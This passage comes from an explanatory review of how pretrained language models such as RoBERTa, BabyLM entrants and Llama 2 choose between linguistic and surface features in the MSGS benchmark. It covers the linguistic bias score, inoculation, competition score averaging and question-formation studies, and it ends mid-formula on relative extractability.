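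The auxiliary sentences show whether what the classifier learned carries over to the new templates. They fit both rules, so they cannot show which one it follows, but they can reveal a third rule, such as "label 1 if the first verb ends in *-ing*". This rule fits both training sentences and both inoculation sentences, because the main verb comes first in all four. It gets both test sentences wrong, as the "the" rule does, so a classifier that followed it would seem to rely on "the" if judged by the test sentences alone. However, the first-verb rule also gets both auxiliary sentences wrong, whereas the "the" rule gets both right. Such a positional rule is harder to maintain in the full task, because the task uses several types of sentence and varies the order of their clauses.

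### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarize each run with the linguistic bias score (LBS), which is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. Let TP be the number of sentences with linguistic label 1 that the classifier labels 1, and FN the number it labels 0. Let TN be the number with linguistic label 0 that it labels 0, and FP the number it labels 1. Then

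LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose the test set has 500 sentences with each linguistic label, and the classifier follows the linguistic rule on 80% of each group. Then TP and TN are both 400, and FP and FN are both 100. The numerator is 160,000 − 10,000 = 150,000 and the denominator is √(500⁴) = 250,000, so the LBS is 0.6. When the labels are balanced and the errors fall equally on both groups, as here, the LBS is twice the accuracy minus one. If all 200 errors fell on sentences with label 0, accuracy would still be 80% but the LBS would be about 0.65.

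Every test sentence has opposite linguistic and surface labels, so a classifier that always follows the surface rule scores −1, and one that follows it 80% of the time scores −0.6. A score of 0 is harder to interpret because the classifier might be guessing, following a third rule unrelated to either feature, or giving every sentence the same label. In the last case, the formula is undefined and researchers conventionally record 0.

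Average scores can also be ambiguous. If ten runs score 0.9 and ten score −0.9, each classifier has settled almost completely on one rule, yet the average is 0, the same as for 20 classifiers that guess. The first result would mean that small differences in fine-tuning decide which rule a classifier adopts, and the second that classifiers adopt neither. The worry is realistic because Warstadt and Bowman's reflexive classifiers differed widely when only the random starting values changed. Warstadt and colleagues therefore plot the whole distribution of scores, as do some later papers that use MSGS. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) shows every subtask because the full distribution gives a better view of a model's behaviour than the aggregate, and *More Room for Language* (2024) plots 20 runs for each pair of features.

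### The models and the number of runs

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 RoBERTa models, which cover the same amounts of pretraining as those in the probing study above. They pretrained 12 of them on Wikipedia and self-published books, three at each of four amounts from 1 million to 1 billion words. To get these, they trained 25 models at each of the three smaller amounts and 10 at 1 billion words, then kept the three at each amount that best predicted held-out text. The thirteenth model tested was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

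They fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, one with no inoculation and three with different amounts. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 runs across all 13 models.

Although there are many runs in total, each comparison rests on only a few. At each of the four smaller pretraining amounts, a given task and inoculation level has nine runs, from three models at three learning rates. RoBERTa-base has three, all from the same pretrained model.

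### Results on the control tasks

Nearly all the models learned nearly all the features when no other feature competed with them. Scores on the five surface features were at or near the maximum for every amount of pretraining. Models also learned morphology and syntactic position with little pretraining. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly only on syntactic category and syntactic construction.

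To compare features only in models that can learn both, Warstadt and colleagues required a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7 on each feature's control task. This corresponds to 85% accuracy when the labels are balanced and the errors fall evenly across them. If a model scored lower at a given learning rate, they dropped its results at that rate for every ambiguous task with that feature, or greyed them out in the plots.

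The filter is necessary, but it changes which tasks the overall distributions include. At 1 million and 10 million words of pretraining data, it removes many of the tasks that involve syntactic category and construction, but at 100 million words these tasks are included again. Differences between the overall distributions across pretraining amounts therefore partly reflect differences in the tasks. The results for individual pairs of features avoid this problem, and Warstadt and colleagues report that these results show the same trend.

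### Which feature the models followed

With no inoculation, the 12 smaller models mostly followed the surface feature. This includes the models trained on 1 billion words, which had passed the control tasks for all four linguistic features. (Entries to a later competition for models pretrained on little text also had largely negative scores, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), with a few clear exceptions.)

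RoBERTa-base was the only model with a linguistic bias. Warstadt and colleagues call this bias consistent but add that the model still adopted the surface rule much of the time, and Warstadt describes the outcome as "50/50" in lecture slides. The most striking results came from the tasks with lexical content, where the presence of "the" predicted the training labels perfectly, yet RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature instead. No other model did so without inoculation.

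The outcome also depended heavily on which surface feature was competing with the linguistic one. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, even with little pretraining and no inoculation, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic feature. They also favoured the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a", though less strongly than title case, and Warstadt's slides list the first word of the sentence as another strong bias. The "surface bias" is therefore an average over these five surface features. The same models would have appeared to have a linguistic bias if all five had been like sentence length, and even RoBERTa-base might not have shown one if they had all been like title case.

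One possible reason is that the surface features aren't equally easy to detect. Title case changes most words in a sentence, while no single word shows that a sentence is long. *More Room for Language* found that length was generally the hardest surface feature for its models to detect and morphology the easiest linguistic one. The control tasks can't reveal much about such differences because most of the scores are near the maximum. Measures of extractability are meant to capture them.

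The linguistic bias appears somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, which is also roughly how much text ELMo and BERT had seen when they brought the first large gains in language understanding. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be of little help for most applications below some threshold in this range, which could explain why language models took so many years to become useful for them. But ELMo had seen about 1 billion words, an amount at which the RoBERTa models still favoured surface features. Unless ELMo's different architecture gave it a stronger linguistic bias, such a bias can't have been necessary for those gains.

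### Inoculation

The fully ambiguous tasks can't rank two models that both follow the surface feature. To rank such models, Warstadt and colleagues adapted a method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which investigated why models fail on challenge sets. A model may fail because it can't handle the phenomenon being tested, or only because its training data never required it to. Liu and colleagues further trained an already trained model on a small number of challenge examples, then retested it on both the challenge set and the original test set.

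They distinguished three outcomes. If the model now does well on both sets, the original training data was probably at fault. If nothing changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If performance on the original set falls, the challenge data conflicts with the original data in some way. They observed all three with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence made one model much less accurate, but training it on 100 such examples (under 0.03% of the size of its original training set) closed more than 90% of the gap. Training on misspelled examples closed very little of the gap caused by misspellings.

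On a challenge set about numbers, the same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples but became less accurate on the original data. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the challenge examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label, so the model could have learned this pattern during inoculation instead, exchanging one shortcut for another.

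MSGS applies the treatment during training rather than afterwards. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training examples (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with inoculation sentences labelled according to the linguistic feature. Only the linguistic rule then fits all the training data, but the surface rule still fits at least 99% of it. Because the test sentences use different templates, a new shortcut learned from the inoculation sentences would raise the LBS only if it also worked on those templates.

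The table combines these results with those from the control tasks. The last column gives the share of inoculation sentences at which the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule across the remaining tasks.

| Words of pretraining | Linguistic features learned well in control tasks | Rule followed without inoculation | Point of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 of 4 | Mostly surface | Not completed at 1% |
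| 10 million | 2 of 4 | Mostly surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | 4 of 4 | Mostly surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | 4 of 4 | Mostly surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | 4 of 4 | Linguistic in some runs, surface in others | Already under way at 0% |

The transition point varies between tasks. When morphology competed with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 inoculation sentences to adopt the linguistic rule, whereas the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to adopt it reliably. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the title-case rule but never adopted the morphological one. A model that relies less on a surface feature therefore hasn't necessarily adopted the intended linguistic feature.

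Inoculation also strengthens the case that the surface bias was a preference. A model pretrained on 100 million words ignores the linguistic feature when all 10,000 fine-tuning examples support it, but follows it when 100 of those examples contradict the surface feature. The model evidently could have learned the linguistic rule from the original data, but fine-tuning led it to the surface rule instead.

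### Three measures of the gap

Models needed more pretraining data to favour linguistic features than to learn them. The smallest amount at which models passed all the linguistic control tasks was 100 million words, and the smallest at which one showed a linguistic bias was about 30 billion, or 300 times as much. This ratio is very imprecise because Warstadt and colleagues tested only five amounts. Models became able to learn all four features somewhere between 10 million and 100 million words, and the bias appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion, so the true ratio could be anything from 10 to 3,000.

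Inoculation measures the gap as a number of fine-tuning examples. For a model trained on 1 billion words, between 10 and 30 disambiguating sentences in 10,000 were enough to begin shifting its preference towards the linguistic feature. A model trained on 100 million words needed between 30 and 100. This measure is the most useful one for someone deciding how much corrective data to collect for a particular model. It also allows comparisons between models that never favour the linguistic feature without disambiguating examples. However, the numbers apply to clean generated sentences that differ only in the relevant features, and real corrective examples would rarely be as informative.

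The last measure compares scores within a single model. The control score and the LBS are both Matthews correlations, so the same model can score near 1 on the control tasks for two features and well below 0 when those features compete. This comparison shows the gap without assuming anything about other models or amounts of data. But the size of the difference between the two scores is not meaningful, because the control score concerns one feature and the LBS also depends on the competing feature. A model with a given control score for morphology can have a positive LBS against length and a negative one against title case.

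### Whether the features were already encoded

Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the control tasks that most of their models encode both kinds of feature before fine-tuning. They argue that memorization can't explain the scores, because the test sentences come from new templates. But fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples could also teach a model a feature it didn't learn in pretraining, so a high control score directly shows only that the pretrained model learns the feature easily.

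Warstadt and colleagues did not test an untrained network, the natural baseline here, as for probes. Dividing the vocabulary between fine-tuning and test partly makes up for this. In the morphology task, a classifier has to recognize "slept" as an irregular past-tense verb without having seen the word during fine-tuning. Although fine-tuning can teach it to look for such verbs, it can hardly teach it that "slept" is one, so this information must come almost entirely from pretraining. The same reasoning applies to unseen adjectives and to words like "eager". It is weaker for syntactic position, where the *-ing* verbs may recur and the network might learn to locate the main verb from the training templates. The smaller models' low scores on syntactic category and construction also help make up for the missing baseline, because they show that 10,000 examples aren't enough to build every feature.

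Probes give more direct evidence because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Their accuracy on syntactic tasks levelled off at about 10 million words of pretraining. In *The MiniBERTas*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that even a model trained on 1 million words scored within 7.1 F1 points (a measure of accuracy) of RoBERTa-base at naming the grammatical relation between two words. This agrees with the early success on the control tasks, although grammatical relations are not among the four linguistic features in MSGS.

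Even if every feature was present early, the MSGS results fit two explanations of the later change in preference. Warstadt and colleagues argue that further pretraining mainly teaches the model which features matter. But it may also keep making the linguistic features easier to extract after the control scores have reached their maximum. A model could then come to favour them because they had become the easier option, without having learned anything general about their importance.

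### Narrow templates and the jump to 30 billion words

Each feature in MSGS stands for a broad category, but the tasks test only one version of it. "Morphology" means irregular past-tense verbs, and "lexical content" means the word "the". Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their features don't come close to covering the relevant possibilities, so they draw no strong conclusions about which particular linguistic features RoBERTa favours. They also note that models like RoBERTa-base still adopt shallow rules on natural tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They think this is because such judgements combine syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, and a preference for such complex features should take more data to learn.

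The models also differ in size, not only in the amount of pretraining. The ones trained on 1 million words have 6 layers and 45 million parameters, and all the others have 12 layers and 125 million. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks to prevent overfitting on small datasets, and kept the size constant within each amount of data. Size could therefore help explain why the models trained on 1 million words never completed the transition, but it can't explain the differences among the rest.

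RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as the models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words, but it was pretrained on more text, which included news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books. Its developers also used larger batches, so it processed more text before each parameter update. The only change from a surface bias to a partly linguistic one therefore coincides with a change of corpus and training procedure, and it was observed in only one pretrained model.

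The evidence that data quantity matters is better up to 1 billion words, where the corpus stays the same and models pretrained on 1 billion words need less inoculation than models pretrained on 100 million. These models vary in how long they trained, but two of the three at 1 billion words each have a counterpart at 100 million with the same architecture, batch size and maximum number of training steps. Comparing each pair would come close to isolating the effect of more text, but the published distributions combine all three models at each amount and don't show the pairs separately.

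## How the amount and kind of pretraining data change the preference

In the original MSGS experiments, only RoBERTa-base showed a linguistic preference. Researchers have since run parts of MSGS on many more models. Most of these results come from the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain the best language model on roughly as much text as a child hears.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The organizers supplied the pretraining text for the Strict track (100 million words) and the Strict-Small track (10 million). More than half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, such as film subtitles and talk to children, and the rest came from sources such as children's books and Wikipedia. In the Loose track, teams could choose their own 100 million words and add unlimited non-linguistic data, such as images or music. Thirty-one teams entered 162 models.

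The organizers announced only two weeks before the deadline that MSGS would count toward the overall score, so that teams could not tailor their models to it. It made up 20% of that score. The organizers kept six of the 20 ambiguous tasks, which pair three linguistic features (the control construction, a main verb in *-ing*, and an adjective) with two surface features (the presence of "the", and whether "the" comes before "a"). None of the training sets contained inoculation sentences. The organizers also removed every sentence with a word that occurred less than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, because the small models would have learned little about such words.

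For comparison, they tested the public RoBERTa-base and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which both had far more pretraining. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The published MSGS scores were 0.24 for RoBERTa-base, 0.26 for Llama 2, 0.47 for ELC-BERT, which won the Strict track, and 0.58 for Contextualizer, which won the Loose track. If these were average linguistic bias scores, all four models would favour linguistic features, and ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, trained on 100 million words, would do so much more strongly than Llama 2, which was trained on over 10,000 times as much text.

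### What the published score averages

The published scores mix how well a model learns features with which features it prefers, so they are not average linguistic bias scores. Jumelet, Langedijk and colleagues (2023) explain in *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM*, a paper by one of the competing teams, that the final score averages over five unambiguous tasks, which are the control tasks for the three linguistic and two surface features, and six ambiguous ones. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* lists the same 11 tasks and defines each benchmark's score as the mean over its subtasks.

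This moves the neutral point away from 0, since a model that learns all five features perfectly and has no preference on average scores (5 × 1 + 6 × 0)/11 = 0.45. A model that learns them perfectly and always follows the surface rule scores (5 − 6)/11 = −0.09. Llama 2's 0.26 is thus what we would expect from a model that learns the features well and leans towards the surface ones. Learning to detect "the" also raises a model's score, since that is one of the control tasks.

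An appendix gives the scores on the ambiguous tasks separately. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it, as (11 × published score − 6 × ambiguous mean)/5. Rounding in the published figures could change its values by a few hundredths.

| Model | Pretraining text | Published score | Mean of six ambiguous tasks | Implied mean of five control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
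| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 | 0.97 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | 0.13 | −0.39 | 0.75 |

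The implied control means are all plausible, which supports this account of the average. On the ambiguous tasks alone, only Contextualizer and the larger ELC-BERT have positive means, and ELC-BERT's is close to zero, at 0.10. The appendix describes ELC-BERT's scores as high and positive on average, which fits the published average of 0.47 but not the 0.10.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, a later review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), describes these results more cautiously. It calls ELC-BERT's preference for syntactic rules weak in the Strict track, which matches the mean of 0.10. It also counts the Strict-Small version among the models that follow surface rules, which is too strong for a mean of −0.01 from scores between −0.71 and 0.95. That version's implied control mean of 0.65 means that it scored below 0.7 on at least one control task. The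 original MSGS study would have excluded the ambiguous tasks with that task's feature.

### One feature accounts for ELC-BERT's score

The average hides large differences between the six tasks:

| Linguistic feature | Surface feature | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction | Contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
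| Control construction | "The" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in *-ing* | Contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in *-ing* | "The" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective | Contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective | "The" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |

ELC-BERT's mean is positive only because of the two main-verb tasks. Without them it would be −0.26, while Llama 2's would rise from −0.24 to 0.06, so the ranking of the two models depends on whether the main verb is among the features. A model does not necessarily favour a feature that is easy to learn. Llama 2 ignores the main verb, which the original MSGS models learned to recognize after very little pretraining. Yet it almost always follows the control construction rather than the presence of "the", although models with little pretraining struggle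 even to learn that construction.

ELC-BERT's architecture may explain its preference for the main-verb feature. ELC-BERT is a variant of LTG-BERT, a transformer designed for small corpora. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. LTG-BERT's attention mechanism treats the relative positions of words separately from their content, which might help a model locate the main verb. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* found that plain LTG-BERT also reliably prefers the main-verb feature.

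However, BootBERT, which the same study built on LTG-BERT's architecture, did not show this preference. The two models differ mainly in their training. Like LTG-BERT, BootBERT predicts masked words, but it also learns to reproduce the activations of a second network, whose parameters are a moving average of BootBERT's own. It also splits its layers into an encoder, which never receives the masked positions, and a decoder, which fills them in. LTG-BERT's attention mechanism is therefore not enough to produce the preference, but the study could not identify which part of BootBERT's method removed it.

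### Llama 2 and the claim that more data helps

RoBERTa-base's mean of −0.37 is surprising, because the same public model was the only one to show evidence of a linguistic preference in the original MSGS study. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference. The organizers kept two surface features that models tend to favour and left out sentence length, which most models ignored in favour of the linguistic feature. They also left out morphology, one of the easiest linguistic features to learn.

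The choice of tasks can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because they disagree even on tasks they share. In the original study, RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature over the presence of "the". In the BabyLM results, it scores −0.95 when that linguistic feature is the main verb. The filtered training set for this task has 7,306 sentences rather than 10,000, and the BabyLM organizers used their own fine-tuning settings. They warn that the filtering rules out direct comparison with earlier evaluations. But if such changes can reverse the result, the linguistic preference of RoBERTa-base was not very robust.

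Llama 2's results count against the claim that enough pretraining text produces a preference for linguistic features. It was pretrained on dozens of times more text than RoBERTa-base, yet both models follow the surface feature in four of the six tasks. Llama 2 leans more towards the linguistic feature than RoBERTa-base in three tasks and less in the other three.

But the two models differ in more than the amount of text. Llama 2 has more than 500 times as many parameters, and it predicts the next word, so its representation of a word contains no information about the words that follow. The organizers chose their default fine-tuning settings because they worked for the small baseline models, and those settings may suit a model with 70 billion parameters less well. Llama 2's implied control mean is only 0.86, so the model may not have learned every feature reliably. A fair test of the claim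 would require fine-tuning copies of a single model saved at different points during pretraining, or models that differ only in how much text they were pretrained on, as the original study did with up to 1 billion words.

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published MSGS scores. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence about which features current models prefer.

### How much a single score can vary

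The BabyLM results give one score per task and model, although MSGS scores vary widely between fine-tuning runs. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* reran the six ambiguous tasks with 15 runs each, from three learning rates and five random seeds. The averages were as follows:

| Architecture | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| T5 | −0.68 | −0.57 |
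| RoBERTa | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| BootBERT | −0.77 | −0.68 |

Every model favours the surface features, whether it was pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount raised the score by 0.20 for OPT and by about 0.1 for T5 and BootBERT, and made almost no difference for the other two models. The LTG-BERT and BootBERT models trained on 10 million words were also smaller than those trained on 100 million. The standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.35, so most of these changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

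BootBERT trained on 100 million words had a mean of −0.22 on the ambiguous tasks in the competition, including a score of 0.96 on one of the main-verb tasks, but its mean was −0.68 with repeated runs. ELC-BERT has only competition scores. If repeated runs lowered its mean by the same amount, it would fall from 0.10 to about −0.36, close to plain LTG-BERT. This may overestimate the drop, since the competition and repeated-run scores for OPT at 100 million words were much closer (−0.39 and −0.44).

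The competition's rules may also have inflated some scores. Teams could choose their own fine-tuning settings, and the evaluation software used the same sentences to choose settings and to run the final test. This commonly causes overfitting, and it is particularly harmful for MSGS because the test sentences reveal which rule the researchers hope to see. Suppose a model adopts the linguistic rule in a quarter of its runs, scoring 0.9, and the surface rule in the rest, scoring −0.9. Its true average is −0.45. A team that tries three settings and keeps the best will report 0.9 with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, so its expected score is about 0.14. That score would suggest a slight linguistic preference, even though the pretrained model clearly prefers the surface rule.

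### More words or more training

The competition limited the size of the training corpus, but not how often a model could read it. ELC-BERT, the winning model, made more than 450 passes over the 100-million-word corpus. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, it therefore processed about as many training samples as BERT, even though its corpus was only about 3% as large. A smaller version of ELC-BERT made more than 2,000 passes over 10 million words. Contextualizer instead combined passages from different contexts into new training samples, 40 times for each passage, which produced as many samples as a corpus of 4 billion words. Its developers found that this worked better than making 40 passes over the same samples.

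The two models with positive means on the ambiguous tasks were trained on little text but for a long time, so the amount of training may matter more than the amount of text. BootBERT is some evidence against this. It also made many passes over 100 million words, training for 62,500 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences, but still preferred the surface features.

Jumelet and colleagues varied the number of passes a model made over 10 million words of training data. Going from 20 passes to 200 raised its accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 73.5% to 76.6%, and its score on language-understanding tasks from 72.3 to 74.0. Its MSGS score was 79.2 after 20 passes, 80.7 after 40, 80.0 after 100 and 80.9 after 200, and the team concluded that longer training did not help on MSGS. These MSGS scores are weak evidence about preference because they use accuracy or F1 rather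 than the linguistic bias score and include the control tasks.

The team's highest MSGS score, 82.1, came from a model that first trained on text marked with phrase structure. A program had inferred this structure without human annotations. An otherwise similar model without this stage scored 80.7 after the same 40 passes. Explicit information about structure might increase the preference for it, but the gain is small and could come entirely from the control tasks.

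### Pretraining with the facts supplied

Pretraining teaches a model both facts and grammar, and each takes up some of the capacity of its parameters. A model that could look up facts might devote more of its parameters to grammar and come to favour linguistic features without more pretraining text. *More Room for Language* tested this idea on 400 million words from the most visited articles of English Wikipedia.

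The researchers used another language model to paraphrase every passage. The model being pretrained had to fill in masked words in the original passage while a second network supplied information from the paraphrase. If the masked word was a city's name, for example, the model could get it from the paraphrase instead of remembering it. The paraphrases stood in for documents a search system would retrieve, with the advantage that they were always relevant. To study the effect of less reliable retrieval, the researchers also trained versions in which 25% or 50% of the paraphrases came from unrelated passages.

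They then removed the second network and tested the language model alone. Since the model had come to expect input from the missing network, they put a simple linear layer in its place and trained only that layer, which they call a patch. They also patched the models that had trained without retrieval, to check whether the patch itself changed the results. The average linguistic bias scores were:

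| Parameters | No retrieval, no patch | No retrieval, patched | Retrieval, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | −0.55 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 28 million | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.53 |
| 98 million | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.37 |

Between patched models, retrieval changes the MSGS score by 0.03 or less at every size. The largest model scored −0.47 without retrieval and −0.37 with it, but patching the model trained without retrieval raised its score to −0.40. The patch can't have taught it much about grammar, and the researchers attribute that change to the high variance of MSGS. The versions with unreliable retrieval scored −0.38 and −0.37, about the same as the version with perfect paraphrases.

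Retrieval changed what the models represented. The largest model became much worse at recalling facts, while a linear probe recovered grammatical relations from its activations slightly more accurately (80.2% with retrieval, 78.1% without). This improvement was statistically significant at all three model sizes. Access to syntax improved with almost no change in preference, which is further evidence that the two can develop separately.

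The same study measured BERT for reference and got a score of −0.10. BERT is only slightly larger than the study's 98-million-parameter model but was trained on more than 3 billion words. Its higher score therefore fits the view that more text weakens the surface preference. But BERT's architecture and corpus also differ, and its score is still negative.

### Forming questions

Experiments on English questions give a more favourable picture of pretraining. In the usual version, a network receives a statement and must produce the corresponding yes-or-no question. The training statements are consistent with two rules, as these examples show:

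| Use | Statement | Moving the main clause's auxiliary | Moving the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The dog can bark. | Can the dog bark? | Can the dog bark? |
| Training | The dog can see the cat that will sleep. | Can the dog see the cat that will sleep? | Can the dog see the cat that will sleep? |
| Test | The dog that will sleep can bark. | Can the dog that will sleep bark? | Will the dog that sleep can bark? |

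In the training examples, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one in the sentence. In the test sentence, a relative clause attached to the subject puts another auxiliary before the main one, so the first word of the answer distinguishes the two rules. The network is also trained to repeat statements unchanged, including ones like the test sentence, so a failure on the test can't be due to never having seen a relative clause in that position.

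McCoy, Frank and Linzen used this design in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020) with networks that had no pretraining. Five of the six architectures favoured a linear rule. They also tested a second task, changing the tense of a sentence. Across both tasks, networks consistently favoured structural rules only when the parse tree was built in, so that they combined words in the order the tree specifies. They concluded that human-like generalization might require a built-in syntactic structure.

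Pretraining can also lead a model to prefer structural rules. In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), Mueller, Frank and colleagues used T5 and BART, two pretrained transformers that turn one text into another, along with multilingual versions of both. They fine-tuned the models to form questions and to turn active sentences into passive ones, in English and German. The pretrained models generally followed the structural rule, while networks that learned the tasks from scratch did not. The pretrained models had no built-in parse trees, so the preference must have come from ordinary text, though from far more of it than a child hears.

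This seems to conflict with the MSGS results, in which most pretrained models follow surface rules. But as in Warstadt and Bowman's question task, a model may be using what it learned about English questions in pretraining, whereas pretraining doesn't teach it to put sentences into class 1 if their main verb ends in *-ing*. Success with questions may therefore reflect knowledge of English rather than a general preference for structure.

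This explanation is incomplete, because BERT also followed the structural rule in Warstadt and Bowman's tense task, where the labels were just as arbitrary. But the competing rule in that task was about word order, since it referred to the first verb. Models may prefer structure to word order and prefer the presence of "the" to both.

### Knowing the rule without favouring it

The BabyLM Challenge also tested models on questions, but without fine-tuning. Each model had to assign a higher probability to a correctly formed question than to a similar incorrect one, so chance was 50%. RoBERTa-base succeeded on 98% of the pairs and Llama 2 on 91%. ELC-BERT scored 94% after training on 100 million words and 88% after 10 million. OPT, a next-word predictor like Llama 2, scored 85% and 70% after training on the same amounts.

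These scores measure what a model has learned about English, as probing does, but they are weak evidence of which features it will favour in a new task. RoBERTa-base has the best score on questions and nearly the worst on the ambiguous tasks in the table above. It clearly distinguishes good questions from bad ones, but it learned to sort sentences by the order of "the" and "a" when it could have used the main verb.

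A newer benchmark gives much lower scores. Bazin and colleagues summarize *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, in which Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested constructions that linguists often cite as too rare in children's input to be learned without innate help. The benchmark, PoSH-Bench, contains 4,500 sentence pairs in nine categories. They cover yes-or-no questions, the interpretation of pronouns, limits on which words can move to the front of a question, and the contraction "wanna". (English speakers accept "Who do you wanna invite?" but not "Who do you wanna come?")

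Yang and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next word, with 30 or 110 million parameters. They trained them on 10, 30 or 50 million words, either from Wikipedia or from a corpus that was 75% transcribed speech. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words chose the correct sentence in 65% of pairs overall. It barely exceeded chance on questions, whatever the amount or kind of text. Accuracy on some other constructions did not improve with more data, and sometimes fell.

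These near-chance results on questions contrast with OPT's 70% on the BabyLM pairs after the same 10 million words. Both are next-word models, so the difference probably comes from the test sentences. A pair is easy if the wrong version contains a short sequence of words that is unusual in itself, because a model can reject it without working out which clause the auxiliary belongs to. Accuracy on questions therefore depends heavily on how often the pairs contain such local clues.

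### Child-directed speech and Wikipedia

Speech to children has short sentences and simple vocabulary, which might make its structure easier to discover, and it contains many questions. To test its effect on preference, *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) pretrained transformers of the same general type as T5 on different corpora, then fine-tuned them on ambiguous examples of question formation and passives. Models trained on simpler language, such as speech to children, came to favour the structural rule with about a tenth as much text as models trained on Wikipedia or web pages.

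They also varied the network's depth and width. The number of parameters alone did not predict which rule a model followed, and adding layers favored the structural rule more than widening each layer did. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing models that differ in both design and data, such as RoBERTa-base and Llama 2.

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) also studied child-directed speech but got a conflicting result. They trained a transformer and an older type of network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues report that neither network followed the structural rule for questions. The transformer had only four layers, so if depth matters as much as Mueller and Linzen found, it may have been too shallow to benefit from the simpler text. But the two studies also used different architectures and training objectives,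 so we can't tell from them alone whether depth explains the conflict.

Most other comparisons measure grammatical knowledge rather than preference. Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES or Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues report the same accuracy for both on BLiMP, a large set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. But on PoSH-Bench, GPT-2 did better after training on the corpus of mostly transcribed speech than on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues reduced the share of child-directed speech from 40% in their 10-million-word corpus to 18% in their 50-million-word one, and accuracy did not drop noticeably. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent effect of child-directed or transcribed speech across the studies they review.

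They take this as a sign that language models learn differently from children, who hear only speech and might be expected to benefit from it. The inference is uncertain, partly because the corpora that researchers call developmentally plausible vary so much. For example, only about 19% of the training text for the winning model of the second BabyLM Challenge was transcribed speech, because the rules allowed its developers to add educational web pages and synthetic text. Differences in architecture could also hide a modest effect of the text, since models that predict masked words generally do better on BLiMP than those that predict the next word.

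These null results have a more basic limitation as evidence about feature preference, because two corpora could teach a model to recognize the same grammatical sentences and still leave it with different preferences when a new task is ambiguous. Of these studies, Mueller and Linzen's tests that possibility most directly. It found that changing the kind of text had as much effect as a tenfold change in amount. In the repeated BabyLM runs, increasing the text tenfold raised the linguistic bias score by at most 0.20. The two effects are on different scales and come from different tasks, so we can't yet say whether the kind or amount of text matters more in general. An MSGS experiment that varied only the kind of text and kept the model and number of words fixed would allow a direct comparison.

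## Predicting preference from how easily a feature is extracted

Researchers use MSGS to find out which feature a model prefers by fine-tuning the model and looking at its answers. Lovering and colleagues tried to predict that preference beforehand from how easily the model learns each feature on its own.

### The hypothesis

They call the feature that always determines the label the target feature, *t*. A feature that often accompanies it in training but doesn't determine the label is the spurious feature, *s*. They propose that a fine-tuned model's use of *t* depends partly on its relative extractability,

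MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*),

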